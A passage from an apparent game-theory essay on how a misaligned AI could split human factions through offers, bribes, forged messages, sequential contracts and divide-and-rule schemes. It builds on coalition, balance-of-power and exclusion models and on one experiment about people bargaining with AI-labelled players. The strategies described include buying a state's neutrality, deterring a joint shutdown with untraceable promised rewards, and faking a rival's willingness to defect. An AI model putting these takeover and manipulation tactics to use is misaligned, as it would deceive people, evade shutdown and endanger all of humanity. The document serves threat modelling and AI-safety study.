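| 30 | 50 | 100 | Yes, but only with a 50–50 split |
| 40 | 40 | 80 | Yes, if each faction gets at least 40 |

In the opening example, the AI and either state could together take all 100, so w1 and w2 were both 100 and the alliance would have been safe only if m were at least 50. The AI was willing to keep 40, so no division between A and B could have protected their alliance.

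The value of m depends on the AI's alternatives. It is close to zero if the AI expects humans to shut it down. If the AI could hide safely for years, it might hold out for more, and would then have less to offer. Humans could also try to raise m by paying the AI to stay out, but the payment would come out of their own 100. If they guaranteed the AI a share of m, the condition would become 2(80 − m) ≤ 100 − m, so they would have to give the AI at least 60.

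An alliance may have enough to satisfy its members and still fail because it divides the prize badly. Let w1 be 90, w2 be 50 and m be 20, so that the AI can offer faction 1 as much as 70 and faction 2 as much as 30. These offers add up to exactly 100, so the alliance can hold only if it gives 70 to faction 1 and 30 to faction 2. An equal split would lead faction 1 to side with the AI. Faction 1 can therefore use the AI's interest to get a larger share from its ally, without ever dealing with the AI.

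Adding members makes the alliance harder to hold together if each of them could change the outcome by leaving. If w is 80 for every faction and h is 100, two such factions are safe when m is at least 30, but three are safe only when m is at least about 47. New members help most when they let the alliance lose any one member and still win, because the AI would then have to win over several at once, and each would get less.

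This analysis assumes the AI's offers are worth their face value. A faction that doubted the AI's promises would value an offer of 60 at less than 60, and would ask for less to stay in the human alliance.

### How a threatened faction can answer

The player left out of a deal can try to get back in by offering something to one of the other two. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, modelled leaders who want more resources but also want their countries to survive. Their approach suggests that a state facing two attackers can break up their coalition by giving resources to one of them.

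Suppose that three states hold 40, 35 and 25 units of the world's resources, and that any state or coalition with more than half of the total can conquer the rest. The two larger states plan to conquer the smallest and divide its territory. Neither can let the other end up with more than 50 units, because the other could then conquer it. The only division both can accept leaves them with 50 each.

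The smallest state can spoil the plan by giving 10 units to the largest before the war begins, which changes the holdings to 50, 35 and 15. The largest state then has, without fighting, everything it could safely have won in the war. The other two have 50 between them, which is enough to stop it from taking more. The smallest state loses 10 units instead of losing all 25 in the war. It makes the offer to the largest state because bringing the middle one up to 50 would take 15 units.

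A weak AI could save itself from a human alliance in the same way. If A holds 45 units, B 40 and the AI 15, the AI can give 5 units to A and survive with 10. A would gain nothing more by helping B destroy the AI. The model keeps the world's total resources fixed, though, and an AI that kept growing would upset the balance again.

In Wagner's model, a state attacked by two others resists one of them while the other takes its resources unopposed. Niou and Robert Powell each pointed out to him that the victim would do better to buy off the unopposed attacker. Wagner replied that this works only if the opposed attacker cannot respond before the transfer is complete. If it could respond, it would make a counter-offer, and both it and the victim would prefer to join forces against an attacker that tried to exploit the victim's offer. A fast and secret offer from an AI to A may leave B no time to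 respond, because the AI can send weapons designs in seconds, whereas B would need months to negotiate a transfer of territory.

Even with enough time, B's counter-bid may fail if the AI is also willing to bid for B. Suppose the alliance is again worth 100 and a coalition with the AI 80, and the AI insists on keeping 20. The AI can offer A up to 60. If it approaches only A, B can match the offer by giving A 60 and keeping 40, which is better for B than being shut out. But if the AI offers B 60 as well, B would rather accept that than keep 40 in the alliance.

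Wagner also found that a system of three states is, in one well-defined sense, the most stable, while *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* describes systems of three powers as the most prone to war. The two claims are compatible if stability means that the states survive, since a state can survive many wars. Such stability would be little comfort to humans facing an AI, because a balance among A, B and the AI preserves the AI too.

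### How people bargain with a player they take for an AI

The models assume that A will judge an offer by its size, whoever makes it. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested what happens when people believe that one of the other players is an AI. It analysed the choices of 2,234 participants in 776 groups that played an online version of the three-player majority game.

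Each group had 12 points to divide in every round, and any two players, or all three, could settle the division by agreeing on it for ten seconds. A point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round and lost value steadily, reaching zero after two minutes. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each participant received a bonus based on one round chosen at random.

The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was human, and none knew their own label. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of the label alone. In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned about 18 per cent less.

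| In groups with both labels | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the final deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when part of the deal | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Poorer terms accounted for 71 per cent of the gap in earnings, and being left out of deals for the other 29 per cent. Godazgar and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment using the same kind of game, in which women earned less than men mostly because other players left them out.

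The difference began with the opening offers. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind offered an average of 3.3 points to the human-labelled one and 2.4 to the AI-labelled one. Of the two-player deals they made, 62.9 per cent were with the human-labelled opponent and the rest were with the AI-labelled one. The gap in earnings changed little over ten rounds, and it hardly mattered whether the instructions described the AI as independent or as acting for a person.

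Across the groups, 57.8 per cent of the agreements included all three players. Riker's principle and Baron and Ferejohn's model both predict that two players will shut out the third, but they did so less than half the time. Players lost a lot by delaying in this game, which may have made them more willing to settle, and some may also have thought it unfair to leave anyone with nothing.

The results suggest that reluctance to deal with an AI lowers what the AI can get but does not exclude it from coalitions. A real AI might do somewhat better than the labelled players, who had no way of knowing that they carried the label. It would know that others were reluctant and could raise its offers to compensate.

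The 18 per cent is not an estimate of how far a government would discount a misaligned AI's offer. No AI took part, and nothing suggested to the participants that an alliance with one could endanger anyone. The participants were all individuals in the United States, deciding for themselves, and their bonus could not exceed £3.06. A minister who believed that an AI might destroy the country would presumably be far more reluctant to ally with it than someone dividing 12 points, but would also have far more to gain from the right offer.

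Experiments with real AI systems do not yet fill the gap. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports a game in which 216 people, in groups of three, traded chips worth different amounts to different players. Language models then played the same game, but only with each other, so no human had to choose between a human partner and an AI.

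## When accepting the AI's offer is rational for a faction

A state that receives an offer from an AI knows only its odds of winning, unlike a legislator who joins a majority and knows that the majority will win the vote. The state therefore has to compare the gamble of fighting the AI alongside other humans with the gamble of joining the AI against them.

Suppose that the AI always pays what it promised, and that state A cares only about its own expected share of the prize. A should then accept if

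Accepting the AI's offer is rational for a faction, A, if the chance that A and the AI win, multiplied by the share the AI promises A, is greater than the chance that the human alliance wins, multiplied by A's share of a human victory.

The right-hand side is A's reservation value, the minimum the AI's offer must be worth to A for accepting to be rational. The left-hand side includes anything A receives in advance and can keep whatever happens.

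The AI also has a limit. A's help is worth only what it adds to the AI's own prospects, so the most the AI can pay, in expected terms, is

100 × [(chance that A and the AI win) − (chance that the AI beats both states alone)].

If the AI gave A more than this ceiling, it would do better to fight without A. A deal is possible only if the ceiling is higher than the floor.

### How the price depends on the AI's strength

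A contest function, which turns the strengths of two sides into their chances of winning, puts numbers on the floor and the ceiling. Give states A and B a strength of 1 each and the AI a strength of s. A side of strength X beats a side of strength Y with a chance of

X^k / (X^k + Y^k),

where k measures how much an advantage in strength counts. A side that is twice as strong as its opponent wins two times in three if k is 1, and four times in five if k is 2. The victorious human alliance splits the prize of 100 equally. The figures that follow are simple arithmetic on these assumptions, not published results.

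A's floor is 50 × 2^k / (2^k + s^k), and the AI's ceiling is

100 × [(1 + s)^k / ((1 + s)^k + 1) − s^k / (2^k + s^k)].

If k is 1, both expressions reduce to 100 / (2 + s). The floor and the ceiling are equal however strong the AI is, so A and the AI gain nothing by joining forces. If k is 2, both can gain from a deal at every strength of the AI.

| Strength of the AI (s) | A's floor | The AI's ceiling | Room for a deal | Share the AI would promise A if they win |
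|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47 | 63 | 16 | 68 to 92 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 50 to 75 |
| 3 | 15 | 25 | 10 | 16 to 26 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 to 3 |

The range of offers that both A and the AI would accept is widest when the AI is exactly as strong as one state. As the AI grows stronger, A will accept smaller offers because it expects less from the human alliance. But a very strong AI also gains little from A's help, which at s = 10 raises the AI's chance of winning only from 96 to 99 per cent. A's willingness to accept a small offer is therefore a poor sign of how hard the AI would try to recruit it.

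Together, A and the AI gain exactly what B loses. At s = 1, B expects 40 if A stays in the alliance and 20 if A leaves. At k = 1, B expects the same whichever side A joins, so A and the AI have no gain to share. A could therefore never profit from a deal if its ministers cared about B's losses as much as their own. If they gave B's losses half the weight of their own, they would want at least 50 instead of 40.

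How much humans lose overall depends on how much A accepts from the AI. At s = 1, the two states expect a combined 80 if they stay united. If A accepts 60, B expects 20, so the total is still 80 and the AI gains nothing. If A accepts 40, humans lose 20 and the AI gains 20. A may accept even less if it fears that B will accept an offer first.

As k increases, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches certainty. For any AI weaker than the two states combined, the floor approaches 50 and the ceiling approaches 100. An offer of 60 falls within that range.

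The AI might ask A only to stay out of the fighting. Suppose B keeps the whole prize if it then wins alone. With k = 2 and s = 1, A's neutrality raises the AI's chance of winning from 20 to 50 per cent. This gain is worth 30 to the AI, less than A's floor of 40, so there is no deal. At s = 2, the gain is still 30, but A's floor drops to 25, so a deal is possible. The AI has to be about 1.4 times as strong as one state for the gain to cover A's floor. The real threshold may be lower, because neutrality also spares A the losses of war.

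Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, describes a similar pattern among human states. An expanding power that is already stronger than its opponents doesn't need active help, and often lets a smaller state take some of the spoils in return for a pledge not to join the other side. Hitler used this method with Italy, the Soviet Union, Japan, Hungary and Bulgaria, and by 1941 Germany dominated Europe.

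### When two players gain by joining forces

The difference between k = 1 and k = 2 reflects a general result. Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, found that when three players fight over one prize, two of them ally against the third if and only if the contest function has increasing returns. In the formula above, returns increase when k is greater than 1, so two players' strengths count for more combined than separately.

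Without such an advantage, alliances are hard to explain. In *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, Bloch (2010) argues that allies have to share the prize, which gives each less reason to make an effort, and that each is tempted to leave the work to the other. The economist Kai Konrad calls this the paradox of alliance formation. It applies to the human alliance as much as to a partnership with the AI.

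An AI and a state might be stronger together than the sum of their separate strengths, because the AI could supply skilled work that the state lacks, while the state could supply territory, legal cover and armed guards. Suppose that A and the AI, with a strength of 1 each, have a strength of 3 together instead of 2. Even with k = 1, the AI could now offer up to 42, while A's floor would be 33. In *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, Konishi and Pan (2021) found that meaningful alliances formed only when the allies' efforts were neither too easy to substitute for each other nor too dependent on each other.

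Other models also weaken the k = 1 result. Garfinkel (2004) argued that alliances may not require increasing returns, since allies' tendency to free-ride can itself be a reason to form one. In *The Robustness of ‘Enemy-of-My-Enemy-is-My-Friend’ Alliances*, two players fight separate contests against a common opponent and share no other interest. One can gain by giving the other resources beforehand, even with a contest function like the one with k = 1. An AI in conflict with B could gain by arming A for a border dispute with B.

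Skaperdas also found that the weaker players tend to unite against the strongest. One possible reason is that the members of a winning alliance may fight each other for the prize, as they do in the group of models to which Bloch assigns Skaperdas's. A and B are equal, so each could still expect half the prize if they beat the AI. If A joined the AI instead and the two would fight each other after winning, under the same formula with k = 2, A could expect 55 at s = 0.5, 40 at s = 1 and 9 at s = 3, compared with floors of 47, 40 and 15. A would therefore join only an AI weaker than itself, which fits Caplow's theory. Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), a book of formal models of international conflict, has a chapter on states' alignment decisions.

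Factions can form an alliance even when they expect to fight each other later. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models three members of an authoritarian regime who share the spoils of office according to their power, where any two can try to remove the third. Coalitions can form even though their members foresee turning on each other if they succeed. Two members may also fight while the third stays out.

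The partners an AI attracts may not fight very hard. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) ran a three-player contest in which people could choose whether to ally. Weakly motivated players had a reason to join an alliance and let others do the work, so strongly motivated ones preferred to stand alone. But players seemed to make more effort in alliances they had chosen. The experiment had no AI and no outside threat, but it suggests that a faction that readily accepts the AI's offer might contribute little, and that a reluctant faction might be a better ally.

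A's floor also depends on how well the human alliance works. *Alliances and strategic advantage in contests* (Chang and Sellak, 2025) studies several defenders facing a lone attacker that moves first. The defenders gain a strategic advantage only if they decide together how much to arm. If A and B don't decide together, the chance of winning used in A's calculation is too high, and the AI can buy A for less than the table shows.

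### Why a faction might refuse to unite

A faction can damage the human alliance without joining the AI. Park and Tegmark include this choice in their model, which treats a conflict as a series of battles (a gambler's ruin process). The humans have m parts, while their opponent has n parts and s times the humans' total strength. The humans win each battle with probability 1 / (1 + sm/n), which depends on the ratio between the average strength of the parts on each side.

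Under their formula for the whole conflict, two separate human factions have a 0.20 chance of winning against an opponent with two parts and twice the humans' total strength (n = 2, s = 2). If the factions unite, their chance rises to 0.33.

Any member can veto greater unity, and each member has to pay a cost c up front if all agree. A human victory brings each of them a benefit b in every later period. They discount the future at a rate r, so a benefit one period away is worth e^(−r) times as much as one today. Writing W0 for the chance of winning without greater unity and W1 for the chance with it, a member refuses to unite if

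[1 / (e^r − 1)] × (b / c) × (W1 − W0) < 1.

The left-hand side times c is the value to the member today of the better chance of winning. Under the inequality, a member refuses unity if it means giving up more than that.

Park and Tegmark use it to identify five causes of disunity.

| Cause | What it means in the model |
|---|---|
| Myopia | The member discounts the future heavily (r is high) |
| Naivety | The member underestimates what it would gain from a human victory, compared with the cost of unity |
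| Collaborationism | The member expects to be better off if the humans lose (b is negative) |
| Defeatism | The member overestimates the opponent's strength so much that unity seems pointless |
| Complacency | The member underestimates the opponent's strength so much that unity seems unnecessary |

In the example with n = 2 and s = 2, a member that discounts the future by about 5 per cent a year will give up as much as 2.6 years' worth of benefits for unity. A member with a discount rate of r = 0.5, which values next year's benefits at about 61 per cent of today's, will give up only about a fifth of one year's benefits. One sentence in the paper's section on myopia reverses this effect, stating that a member refuses to make the sacrifice when r is low. According to the inequality and the rest of the section, it refuses when r is high.

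Defeatist factions see little to gain from uniting. If the two factions believe their opponent is 20 times as strong as they are, they will expect unity to raise their chance of winning only from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent. Complacent factions also see little to gain, because they expect to win anyway. An AI could exploit both mistakes by appearing harmless to one faction and unstoppable to another.

The human opponent in Park and Tegmark's model makes no offers, but a bribe is easy to add. Suppose that a human victory is worth 50 to A in total, and that A loses 4 by uniting with B. In the example, unity raises the chance of victory by 13 percentage points, which is worth 6.7 to A, so A would gain 2.7 overall. An AI could bribe A to veto unity with anything over 2.7, although the veto would reduce the two states' combined expected winnings by 13.3. This bribe can be far smaller than one that gets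 A to change sides, because A and B go on fighting the AI separately.

The evidence for the five causes is only suggestive. Park and Tegmark collect public statements by AI industry leaders that could encourage each cause, but concede that the statements do not prove the leaders intended to divide anyone. They also cite Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter charity founded by the packaging industry and its associates. They argue that the charity separated people who wanted to clean up litter from those who wanted less packaging by making waste a matter of individual behaviour. These examples cannot test the model because they were chosen to fit it, and none involves an offer to a faction.

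### Which factions would sell most cheaply

A faction that is losing to a human rival expects little from a human victory. Suppose that A has a strength of 0.5, B has 1.5 and the AI has 1, and that the two states would divide the prize in proportion to their strength. With k = 2, A's floor is 20 and B's is 60. A would accept a smaller offer, but the AI has more room for a deal with B, because B's help is worth 76 to it and A's is worth 30. A's floor would fall to zero if A expected B to seize the whole prize after a joint victory.

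Some states have taken sides because of a third country. According to Schweller, Romania joined the Axis for protection from Russia, Hungary and Bulgaria. E-International Relations' *Bandwagoning in International Relations* reviews a book by Motin that gives three reasons why states side with a potential hegemon, a power that could come to dominate all the others. The reasons are an existing conflict with a third rival, the potential hegemon's offensive capabilities, and the support of great powers.

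A faction that expects the AI to win anyway will also accept a smaller offer. If A believes that the AI is three times as strong as one state when the two are equally strong, A's floor drops from 40 to 15. Schweller calls one version of this behaviour "wave of the future" bandwagoning, in which states join the side they think represents the future. Germany's victories in May 1940 persuaded Japan to abandon neutrality and side with the Axis. "Don't miss the bus" was a popular phrase in Japan at the time. Japan also sided with the Axis because it wanted the French and Dutch colonies in Southeast Asia.

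Leaders who may soon lose power can rationally accept a much smaller offer than their country could. If A's leaders expect to enjoy only a tenth of what a human victory would bring, their personal floor is 4 instead of 40. They would discount a share of the AI's future victory just as heavily, so the AI would have to give them something soon, such as money or help against a coup.

Schweller reviews several scholars who explain alliances by the insecurity of rulers. Deborah Larson argues that siding with a stronger power can help a weak regime by ending foreign subversion, undermining domestic rivals and bringing in economic aid. Steven David adds that fragile leaders may appease a hostile foreign power to deal with a more dangerous enemy at home. In both cases, leaders can rationally accept a deal that is bad for their country.

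People who welcome AI rule might help an AI without being offered anything in return. Park and Tegmark quote the computer scientist Rich Sutton on succession from humans to AI: "We should embrace it and prepare for it." Someone who sees a human victory as a loss would even accept some sacrifice to prevent it. But a person can believe that AIs should eventually succeed humans without being willing to help a particular misaligned AI seize power. A few supporters of AI rule would also matter little unless they controlled something the AI needed, such as a company's servers.

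### Whether states side with the stronger power

Political scientists have long debated whether states respond to a rising power by joining others against it (balancing) or by joining it (bandwagoning). Stephen Walt, the best-known defender of the view that balancing is more common, argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states respond to threats and not to strength alone. In his theory, how threatening a state is depends on its total power, its distance, its ability to attack and how aggressive it seems.

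Walt's findings suggest that an AI would have difficulty buying allies. He studied alliances in the Middle East and Southwest Asia and found far more balancing than bandwagoning. He also tested whether states choose allies to obtain economic or military aid, which is close to what an AI would offer. He concluded that in the Middle East during the Cold War, such aid by itself had relatively little effect on which allies states chose.

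Schweller objected that Walt had looked only at states facing a serious external threat. States that feel safe and want more than they have would not appear in such a sample, yet they are the most likely to join an aggressor for profit. Schweller defined a state's interest as what it would sacrifice to gain what it wants minus what it would sacrifice to defend what it has. He called contented great powers "lions" and opportunists that follow a stronger aggressor "jackals". "Lambs" will sacrifice little to gain more or to defend what they have, and often give in to a threat or try to stay out of its way.

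His examples include many explicit purchases. Before attacking the Dutch in 1672, Louis XIV of France promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year and territory on the coast. Louis also subsidized several German princes and signed a neutrality agreement with Leopold I of Austria. Hitler gave Hungary pieces of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and 1939, and Hungary aligned its foreign policy with Germany's.

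These cases show that great powers have bought allies, but Schweller did not count how often such offers failed. Walt's evidence may be a better guide to a conflict in which every faction recognises the AI as a danger. Even he expected more bandwagoning from weak states, from states without credible allies, and late in a war whose outcome was clear. *Revisionist Economic Prebalancers and Status Quo Bandwagoners* (Campbell 2014), an undergraduate thesis, reports a related claim by other scholars that once a state passes some threshold of power, others stop balancing against it and begin to bandwagon.

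The two accounts therefore imply different ways to hold the human alliance together. If Walt is right, the alliance depends mainly on A seeing the AI as more dangerous than B is. If Schweller is right, A might recognise no danger to itself, and the alliance would also have to offer A some of what it wants.

### Whether any share can make up for extinction

One objection to the whole calculation is that no share of the future is worth a risk of extinction. Some theories of international relations make a similar assumption. Schweller cites lexicographic preferences, under which a state considers gains only when its survival is safe. Niou and Ordeshook's balance-of-power model gives leaders similar priorities.

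The objection is decisive if the AI would treat its allies no better than its enemies. Suppose an AI victory has a one in ten chance of killing everyone. With k = 2 and s = 1, A's help raises the AI's chance of winning from 20 to 80 per cent, and so raises the risk of extinction from 2 to 8 per cent. A faction that puts survival first would refuse any offer.

A faction that weighs survival against gains might refuse too. If A counts extinction as a loss of 1,000, ten times the whole prize, its expected value from refusing is 40 − 20 = 20. If the AI promises a share of x, accepting is worth 0.8 × (0.9x − 100). A would need a share of about 139 to accept, but the whole prize is only 100. If A instead counts extinction as a loss of 100, a promise of 64 is enough.

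The result changes if a victorious AI would always destroy the factions that fought it but might spare its allies. Refusing is then dangerous too, because the human alliance could lose. If B would not destroy A, and A cares only about its own survival, A should compare the risks in the table, again with k = 2.

| Strength of the AI (s) | Risk to A if it refuses | A is safer accepting if the chance that a victorious AI destroys it anyway is below |
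|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 8% |
| 1 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 69% | 74% |
| 10 | 96% | 97% |

Putting survival first therefore makes A very hard to win over when the AI is weak and very easy to win over when it is strong. At s = 10, A should accept even if the AI promises it no share of the prize and A thinks the AI will probably destroy it afterwards. A would refuse if it cared about the survival of B's people as much as its own, because helping the AI makes their destruction more likely.

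Real governments do not always put survival first. Schweller lists rulers from Alexander the Great to Hitler who risked their states' existence to expand. But a state can disappear while most of its people live on, so these cases are weak evidence of how a government would act if it believed that losing meant the death of everyone it governs.

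## Offers that set factions against each other, and what defeats them

An AI can often win a faction's help for less than that faction's share of a human victory, because each faction that accepts an offer lowers what the others can expect. If A accepts, B loses the ally it was counting on and will settle for less. A may accept early for fear of ending up in B's place, and a divide-and-conquer offer exploits this fear with unequal or conditional terms. Economists call B's loss an externality because it falls on someone outside the deal, whom neither A nor the AI has to compensate. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, studied one party making deals with many others. He found that when the offers are public, the resulting inefficiency arises because each deal affects what those who refuse can expect.

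The figures in the following examples are invented, and they assume that the AI pays what it promises.

### A rush to sell

As in the opening example, the AI needs only one state's help, and A and B get 50 each if both refuse. This time the AI offers each only 10. If just one accepts, the other gets nothing.

| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 10 |
| A sells | A 10, B 0 | A 10, B 10 |

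If A expects B to refuse, it does better by refusing too. If A expects B to sell, it does better by selling, because it then gets 10 instead of nothing. Joint refusal and joint sale are therefore both equilibria. In a joint sale the AI gives up 20 and keeps 80, although both states would prefer joint refusal.

A's choice depends on how far it trusts B. If A puts the chance that B will sell at p, refusing is worth 50(1 − p), so A should accept an offer of x when

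p > 1 − x/50.

A would accept an offer of 10 only if it thought B was at least 80 per cent likely to sell. At an offer of 25 the threshold is 50 per cent, and at 40 it is 20 per cent. The AI can therefore offer A less if it makes B seem more likely to sell, for example by forging a message in which B's foreign minister discusses terms.

*Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2010) analyses situations like this one as a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who tries for the stag without his partner gets nothing. The article notes that "divide and conquer" covers several mechanisms, and it separately treats the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player is tempted to cheat even a loyal partner. The AI's offer of 10 would not tempt a state that trusts its ally, but an offer of 60 would.

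The best-known economic model of a rush to sell is in *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991), which asks why customers would sign a contract not to buy from a monopolist's future rival. Chicago School lawyers and economists had argued that customers would not sign, because the monopolist would have to compensate each customer for the loss of lower prices, and that loss is larger than the monopolist's profit.

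Rasmusen and colleagues replied that a customer does not demand compensation for a loss it expects anyway. Suppose there are 100 customers and a rival needs at least 15 of them to cover its costs. The monopolist can keep the rival out by signing up 86. A customer who believes the others will sign also believes no rival will appear, so it loses nothing by signing. If nobody signs, the rival enters and prices fall. Both outcomes are equilibria under some conditions, and the customers prefer the one in which nobody signs.

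The argument requires that the rival cannot survive on a single customer and that the customers cannot coordinate. The rival in the first condition is like a human alliance that one state cannot sustain alone. But the monopolist must win over most of its customers, whereas the AI in the example must win over only one of two states, so a single frightened government can break the alliance.

Rasmusen and colleagues also considered which equilibrium people would expect. The party making the offers usually controls the timing and can use offers that expire quickly to stop people from talking to one another. Making an offer at all may suggest that the party expects to succeed. That inference is weaker for an AI, because sending messages takes it almost no effort and it could send them even if it expected a refusal.

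### Signing factions in turn

The AI does not have to rely on mutual suspicion if it can approach the factions one after another. Suppose it needs data centres in both states and can make each state a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, starting with A. If A refuses, the plan fails and each state keeps 50, so the AI must offer A slightly more than that, say 51.

Once A has signed, B faces a neighbour with new weapons and a reason to use them. B would keep only 1 if it refused, so an offer of 2 is now enough. The AI has spent 53 and keeps 47, even though it did not have enough to give both states what they would have had under unity. A has lost nothing, and B bears almost the whole loss.

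*Contracts and externalities* (Genicot and Ray, 2006) shows that this pattern arises even in a model that rules out coordination failure. The model assumes that a person who refuses a contract is better off when more of the others remain free of contracts. If the party offering contracts cannot approach anyone twice, it first makes good offers to several people at once, then signs the rest one by one on terms close to the worst anyone could expect without a contract.

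If the bidder can come back to people who refused, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the group can hold it off for a while, but never forever. An earlier version, *Contracts and Externalities* (Genicot and Ray 2003), adds that even very patient people, who can force very long delays, end up with less than if all had stayed free. Delay could be worth more to humans facing an AI than in the model, since they might use the time to find and shut down its servers. It would be worth less if the AI were growing.

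Money already spent can also make resistance look hopeless. In another example from Rasmusen and colleagues, a monopolist with 100 customers needs 90 signatures to keep the rival out. It gains 10 per customer if it succeeds, but would have to pay 14 to a customer whose refusal mattered. Buying 90 signatures at that price would cost 1,260, more than the total gain of 1,000.

Suppose, however, that the monopolist has already bought 70 signatures for 980. That money is gone, so the monopolist would now pay 14 each to another 20 customers, at a cost of 280, to secure the 300 it can earn from the 30 who remain. The remaining customers can see this, so the next 10 have no reason to hold out and will sign for nothing. The same reasoning applies to the others, and in the end even the first 70 sign for nothing. Together the customers lose 1,400.

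Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected parts of this analysis in a 2000 comment. They showed that a monopolist able to offer different terms to different customers can profitably exclude a rival even when the customers coordinate as well as they can, and that approaching them one at a time can make exclusion cheaper still. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000), in a reply also called *Naked Exclusion*, welcomed the correction but stressed that such contracts are profitable only under limited conditions. Experiments in *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (2014) support the point about timing, since sellers who approached buyers one at a time excluded rivals significantly more often than sellers who approached them all at once.

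The AI can win B over with a small offer only if it has the power to make that offer final. B controls something the AI needs, so if B could bargain, it might demand a large part of the AI's 47. Rasmusen and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their sequential model, where a customer whose signature is crucial could demand all the monopoly profits. An AI would do best to save its last offer for the faction least able to bargain.

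Unequal offers can work even when everyone answers at the same moment. Halac (2024), in *Contracting for Coordination*, gives an example with two people who each lose 2 by accepting alone and 1 if both accept. Paying each person 1 is enough if each trusts the other to accept, but both might still refuse. If one is offered slightly more than 2 and the other slightly more than 1, the first accepts regardless, and the second then accepts too. The general method is to rank everybody and pay each person just enough to accept if those ranked earlier accept and those ranked later refuse, so identical people receive different payments. Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, proves a similar result for a wider class of problems.

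Part of Halac's lecture covers a firm that can pay its investors only if its project succeeds, which resembles an AI that can reward its allies only if it wins. In one example, each unit of capital raised adds one third to the probability of success, so three units make success certain. One investor has two units and the other has one, and both could earn 10 per cent safely elsewhere. The firm does best to promise 15 per cent to the larger investor, who will accept even if the smaller one stays out, and 10 per cent to the smaller. This costs 0.4 units, compared with 0.5 if the firm secures the smaller investor first. By this logic, an AI would start with the larger faction, whereas Caplow's theory suggests starting with the weaker one.

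### Bribes that nobody collects

In the cheapest scheme, the AI offers to pay any faction whose choice is pivotal, but arranges the offers so that no faction's choice is. A choice is pivotal if it changes the outcome. Suppose three states, A, B and C, vote on whether to let the AI keep its data centres. The proposal needs two votes to pass and would leave each state 30 worse off. The AI promises each state 1 for voting yes, and another 30 if its vote is pivotal.

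| How the other two vote | A's result if it votes yes | A's result if it votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 1 | 0 |
| One yes, one no | 31 − 30 = 1 | 0 |
| Both yes | 1 − 30 = −29 | −30 |

A, B and C each do better by voting yes, whatever the others do, so the proposal passes by three votes to none. No single vote was pivotal, so the AI pays only 3 in all for a decision that leaves the states 90 worse off.

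The scheme comes from *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004), in which a property developer wants to buy a green area from three neighbours and offers each a penny, plus compensation if their vote is pivotal. It works for committees of any size and any voting rule short of unanimity. The briber must be able to commit to its promises and see how everyone voted. The voters care about the decision, not how they voted. They can talk and make informal agreements but cannot sign binding contracts with each other. In the published version, Dal Bó (2007) names the ability to reward pivotal votes differently as a key condition.

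Dal Bó suggests that such cheap bribery could help explain why some interest groups obtain favours worth far more than they spend on politicians. He cites American data in which the average ratio of benefits to spending was around 10,000. The ratio does not show that anyone used pivotal bribes, since the groups might have received many of the benefits without paying. He also found that nearly free bribery stops working if a rival bids against the briber, although it can still work if entering costs the rival even a little.

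States do not usually decide by majority vote whether to fight. The example fits a case where any two of the three could protect the AI's sites by staying neutral, and the AI can see who has stayed neutral. It would fit a cabinet or a company board better.

### Rulers who divide their subjects

Political scientists have used similar models to explain how rulers stay in power even though their subjects could remove them. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), Barry Weingast described a ruler who wrongs one group while another looks on. The two groups can stop him only by resisting together.

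Suppose the ruler takes 30 from group A, and that resistance costs each group 10.

| | B resists | B acquiesces |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | A −10, B −10 | A −40, B 0 |
| A acquiesces | A −30, B −10 | A −30, B 0 |

B gains nothing by resisting, whatever A does. A knows this, so it gives in. The ruler can make B even more likely to go along by giving it a few units of what he took. An AI could similarly pay B to ignore an attack on A.

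B's calculation changes if it expects to be the next victim. If helping A now would deter the ruler from taking 30 from B next year, B gives up 10 to avoid losing 30. It should help as long as it values next year's losses at more than a third of today's. But the two groups must agree on which wrongs both will resist, and Weingast saw constitutions as a way to settle this in advance. In his main example, England in the 1680s, the Tories supported the Crown against the Whigs until James II threatened Tory interests as well. The two parties then combined to remove him in 1688, and the Declaration of Rights set out limits on the Crown that both would defend.

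Human factions could draw up a similar list of acts by an AI, such as taking over a power grid or seizing computing centres, and agree to treat any of these acts as an attack on every faction. An AI that knew the list could avoid the listed acts, or attack one faction so quickly that help from the others came too late.

Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier explained in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004) how a ruler can rob two groups at once by promising to reward whichever one refuses to join a revolt. Suppose he takes 20 a year from each of two groups, A and B, and each considers only this year and next. Removing him is then worth 40 to B. If A proposes it, the ruler takes 45 from A that year instead of 20, takes nothing from B and gives B 25. B gains 45 by staying loyal, which is more than the 40 it would gain by removing him. A foresees this and never proposes a revolt,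 so the ruler keeps taking 20 from each group and never has to pay the bribe.

If the groups looked five years ahead, removing the ruler would be worth 100 to B, but he could offer B only 65 from A's payment and B's own. He would need at least 35 more from another source. Acemoglu and colleagues argued that foreign aid and natural resources help such rulers for this reason, citing Mobutu's Zaire and Trujillo's Dominican Republic as examples. An AI with a large income of its own would have the same advantage. It could deter A from proposing a joint shutdown by letting A know that it would reward B for declining. If this worked, the AI would never have to pay the reward, so investigators looking for payments to B would find none.

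### Wedges between states

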